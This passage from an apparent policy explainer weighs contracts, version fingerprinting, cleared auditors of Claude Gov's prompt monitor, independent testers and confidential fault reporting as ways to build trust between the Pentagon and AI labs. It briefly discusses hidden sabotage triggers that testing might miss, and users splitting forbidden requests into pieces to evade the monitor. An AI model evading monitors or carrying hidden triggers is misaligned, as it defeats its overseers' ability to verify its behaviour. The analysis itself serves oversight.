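Contracts, outside testers, protected reporting and personal contact can each give suspicious people some access to a system, but they answer different doubts.

### Contracts and version controls

The simplest control is to lock the model's version. Testers compute a fingerprint of the model's file, called a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters even one number in the model. The military's computers block any file whose fingerprint doesn't match the approved one. This addresses the fear that a supplier will swap the model after it passes its tests, but it doesn't protect against faults already in the approved file.

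A fixed version also goes out of date, so the appeals court in the Anthropic case cared more about the next model than the one already delivered. "AI three months from now will be totally different," Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The Pentagon could deal with much of this by keeping the old version of a model running until the new one passes the same tests. Suppose testers give both versions 3,000 lawful tasks, and the old one refuses 30 and the new one 60. Chance alone would typically shift the difference by about √(30 + 60), or 9.5, so a gap of 30 is very probably a real change. Officials could then stay with the old version and ask the lab what happened. This would work well against a model that its maker had trained to refuse more, which was the appeals court's main worry,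 but badly against a hidden trigger. It also takes time, which Secretary Hegseth's 30-day target for new models may not allow.

A contract can also require the supplier to announce changes and wait for approval. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, tells agencies to secure this "through contractual clauses or other means", and The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called it the most striking provision. Approval means little unless the official knows what changed, so a useful notice would list the tasks the lab has newly trained the model to refuse, the weaknesses it knows about and any major change in the training data. The Pentagon could also tell the lab when it starts using the model for a new kind of work, such as targeting, without naming the mission.

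Some software buyers ask a third party to hold a copy of the program and release it if the seller goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. For AI, the third party would hold a copy of the model and the software needed to run it, and the military would have the right to keep using both for a fixed period after a split with the lab. This would address commanders' fear of losing a tool in the middle of a war. A lab might worry about theft, since the model is its most valuable secret, and about the military using the copy for things the contract had banned. The military would also have to run the model without the engineers who know how it fails.

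These controls mostly protect the Pentagon. Logs that both sides agree on would do more for the lab, which otherwise has to rely on the military's account of how the model is used. An auditor with a security clearance could use Claude Gov's risk scores to find the riskiest prompts. The auditor could then give the lab a delayed count of breaches, with no details of operations. The delay matters because a sudden rise in targeting requests could reveal that an attack was coming.

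Suppose users send a million prompts, of which 20 break the contract. An auditor who read 3,000 at random would have only about a 6% chance of finding any of the 20. But suppose the monitor flags 10,000 prompts, including 15 of the 20. If the auditor reads 3,000 of those, the chance of finding at least one is:

**1 − 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.995, or more than 99%**

These numbers are invented, and a user who knew how the monitor worked could split a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless. The log would record what someone asked the model, but not what they did with the answer. Still, the monitor already exists on Claude Gov, so the missing parts are someone to read the log and an agreement about what that reader may tell Anthropic.

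A practical objection to these controls is that the Pentagon would have to apply them wherever a prime contractor had built the model into a product. The appeals court accepted this as a reason to exclude Anthropic outright. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. The Pentagon could easily check fingerprints at dozens of companies, but auditing logs at all of them would take a lot of work.

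### Testers neither side controls

An outside evaluator can test an AI system using secrets that the lab and the military won't show each other. The lab reveals its training methods and the system's known weaknesses, the military provides realistic missions, and both get the results without seeing what the other shared. This would help most with doubts about honesty, because neither side would be evaluating itself. Both sides would have to accept the evaluator, perhaps by letting each veto candidates, as companies often do when choosing an arbitrator.

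In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced commercial models. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, does the same. Labs give them access largely through voluntary agreements. Much of their testing concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than military tasks.

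Neither body is fully independent in a dispute like Anthropic's. CAISI's staff don't work for the defense secretary, but they work for the president, who had publicly attacked the company. Britain's institute could give another government's opinion, but it has no authority over American military systems and would need American permission to see secret missions. British defense policy leaves responsibility for military AI with the Ministry of Defence.

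The US government also has federally funded research centers run by nonprofits such as MITRE and RAND. Procurement rules give these centers unusual access to government secrets and companies' proprietary data, and forbid them to use it to compete with private firms. This probably makes them the closest thing to a ready-made evaluator. Their weakness is that the Pentagon pays for much of their work and could stop.

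In a joint red-team exercise, a model's developers and its future users try to break it together. An engineer might know that the model loses track of long documents, and an intelligence officer would know which long document an enemy could forge. Each side also learns something about the other's competence. But the exercise couldn't replace tests that the developers never see.

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Main limitation |
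|---|---|---|
| Government testing of commercial models (US and UK) | Exists | Largely voluntary, and not designed around military missions |
| Federally funded research centers (US) | Exist | Depend on government money |
| Joint red-team exercises under NSPM-11 | Agencies had until October 3 to form partnerships that may include them | Meant to help secure the labs' technology |
| National security AI test range (US) | NSPM-11 put it in a plan due September 3 | Needs funding |
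| Compulsory incident reports from large suppliers (US) | Bill in the Senate | Supplier decides when a weakness is serious |
| Independent approval of every military model | No such body in either country | Would need new powers and cleared staff |

The White House lists the NSPM-11 exercises among ways to protect advanced AI from threats such as "malicious distillation attacks", in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Only "willing" companies take part. Exercises like these could get government and lab engineers used to working together, but they wouldn't show whether a model could safely help choose targets.

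NSPM-11 also ordered officials to start creating a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The reserve could supply some of the evaluators the Pentagon lacks, if the experts get clearances and don't have to judge their own employers' products.

### What pilots tell NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

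The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Experienced aviation specialists read it and may call back with questions. They then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the sender's name, stamped with the date. NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report, but the sender has proof of submitting it.

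If the FAA later finds that a pilot with that proof broke a rule, it normally won't impose a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

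People now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the total has reached about two million. This is strong evidence that a neutral recipient and a firm promise can get people to admit mistakes to a system their regulator pays for. It is weaker evidence that the system made flying safer, because aviation improved in many other ways over the same period. Some pilots also file mainly to protect themselves in case they face a penalty. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the number of reports to work out how common a mistake is.

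Military AI has a similar problem, because the Pentagon can fix a fault but can also drop the company that admits to it. A reporting system would need a host outside the Pentagon's buying offices, with analysts cleared to read classified reports. The analysts could keep the full report on a classified network and tell the lab only what went wrong with the model, such as that it confuses ships with similar names. A soldier could then report an error without revealing the mission to the lab.

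Anonymity would protect soldiers who report faults, because so many of them use these models, but it would hardly protect suppliers. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, while the Pentagon announced only eight companies for its classified networks in May. An official who read about a particular weakness could probably guess whose model it was. Labs would therefore need a legal promise that the Pentagon wouldn't exclude them for a fault they reported promptly, except in cases of sabotage or deliberate concealment.

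Such a promise could make trust matter less. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to report a weakness, the lab lost 30 units on average by staying silent and 100 if officials reacted unfairly to a report. If a legal promise cut that 100 to 20, the lab would lose less by reporting than by staying silent, even if it were certain of unfair treatment. The lab would still have to believe that the promise would hold, because an official could drop it as a supplier and give another reason.

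After a military aircraft crash, safety investigators can already promise confidentiality to witnesses, including people from the company that built the aircraft, while a separate investigation deals with blame. The Pentagon could extend that practice to AI failures before building anything as large as NASA's system. The central record of failures proposed in the Senate committee's defense bill would also be useful, but a compulsory record mostly captures problems people can't hide.

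### Does it help to get to know each other?

From 160 interviews, Captain Calfee came to think that unfamiliarity was a large part of the problem. According to CITP, people in government who remembered the Cold War were sometimes baffled by the ideological objections they met, while younger technologists saw the Cold War as "ancient history". Academics had slightly different concerns from companies. They worried about how the military would use their research, about secret work they couldn't publish, and about dividing universities that had many foreign students.

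Calfee suggested a prestigious one-year government fellowship for science graduates before they took commercial jobs, more military researchers on campuses, and exchanges between the Pentagon and companies. He also wanted the Defense Innovation Board to bring together middle managers as well as leaders, which seems sensible because middle managers are more likely to know why a test is late. The interviews covered a wide range of organizations, but the published summary omits how many people held each view, so it can't show which obstacle mattered most. It also can't show that his remedies work.

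Some exchanges now exist, though Congress had authorized one before Calfee spoke. Under the Pentagon's public-private talent exchange, a Pentagon civilian can work at a company, or a company's employee at the Pentagon, usually for three months to two years. The law bars the company's employee from seeing nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. The Defense Ventures program sends military personnel and civilians to start-ups and investment firms for several weeks. Such visits can teach each side how the other works. They probably do less to ease suspicions of bad faith, since even a friendly engineer can't vouch for what a company's board will do.

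The Army went further in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab. The Army expected each to serve about 120 hours a year, advising on technology in a unit called Detachment 201.

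Critics objected that the officers would be advising a customer of their own industry. Palantir was already a major Army supplier, and within days of the ceremony the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that the commissions influenced the contract. The Army said it would keep the officers away from matters that could benefit their companies. That precaution is right, but it removes much of the safety benefit, because an OpenAI executive who must stay out of decisions about OpenAI's models can't help much with those models' weaknesses. Engineers from several labs who have no sales targets would have less of a conflict of interest and know more about the models' faults.

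Psychologists have studied contact between groups for decades, mostly to learn whether it reduces prejudice. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006). People with more contact were less prejudiced in 94% of the samples. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for only about 4% of the variation in prejudice. If half of all people had a lot of contact and half were prejudiced, a correlation of this size would mean that about 40% of the high-contact group was prejudiced, compared with about 60% of the others.

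The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice most when they have equal status, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the support of the authorities. Pettigrew and Tropp found a stronger negative correlation between contact and prejudice in programs designed to meet those conditions, about −0.29 compared with −0.20 elsewhere, so the conditions helped but weren't essential. A joint red team could meet most of them because its members have to cooperate to find faults, but a recruiting visit probably wouldn't.

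In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green found only 27 studies that randomly assigned people to have contact with another group and measured the results at least a day later. Most found that contact reduced prejudice, but the effects varied, and hardly any of the studies involved engineers and officers. Reducing prejudice also might not make anyone a better judge of a supplier's honesty, and an official who likes a lab's engineers may stop asking for proof.

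CSET found a link between Pentagon experience and favorable views, but this doesn't show that the experience improves people's views, because people who like such work are more likely to choose it. The Pentagon could learn more by filling exchange places by lottery when too many people apply, then comparing the views of applicants who went with the views of those who didn't.

In her CNAS article, Anne Neuberger credits the "listening tour" that followed Google's departure from Project Maven with building trust, and she wants a standing version of it. Labs would explain what their models can and can't do, and the government would still make the decisions. Regular meetings cost little, and they would let engineers raise awkward questions before those questions became evidence in a lawsuit. But the meetings would be easy to cancel during a dispute, when both sides would need them most.

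### Which remedies fit the Anthropic dispute?

The Pentagon and Anthropic each stated several fears, and no single remedy would have answered them all.

| Stated fear | Most useful remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: Anthropic switches Claude off during an operation | A technical briefing, since Anthropic couldn't do this | Little |
| Pentagon: a new version contains hidden sabotage | Outside testers with access to training records | A rare trigger could escape them |
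| Pentagon: a new version refuses lawful tasks | A list of refusals, and tests against the old version | Anthropic might still decline to change it |
| Pentagon: Anthropic interferes in operations | A fixed channel for questions, with no power to approve missions | Officials might still read a question as disapproval |
| Anthropic: Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons | Independent trials with an agreed error limit | Someone has to set the limit |
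| Anthropic: the military breaks the two bans unseen | Logs read by a cleared auditor | Misuse outside the logs |
| Anthropic: the law permits mass surveillance with AI | A new law | The whole problem, until Congress acts |

The first fear would have been the easiest to remove, and the fear of hidden sabotage is the hardest. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government. Testing can only partly solve that problem, whichever company supplies the model.

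More friendly contact probably wouldn't have helped much. Michael and Amodei had been in touch for months, and they mainly disagreed about what the Pentagon should be allowed to do with Claude. An auditor could have told Anthropic that nobody was using Claude for mass surveillance, but the Pentagon would still have wanted the right to use it for anything lawful. The two sides might have compromised by keeping the bans for a year while independent testers measured Claude's reliability, then renegotiating the one on weapons. Hegseth would have had to accept a supplier's limit temporarily, and Anthropic would have had to accept that good test results could end it.

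Future suppliers can't count on the Pentagon offering any of this once a dispute begins. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, more than two weeks after the designation, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The appeals court held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless. It left the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks, Stanciuc reports. A lab that wants a chance to answer a technical suspicion before it loses the contract should therefore ask for one when it signs. The contract could, for example, give the lab ten working days to respond with an outside engineer present, except in real emergencies.
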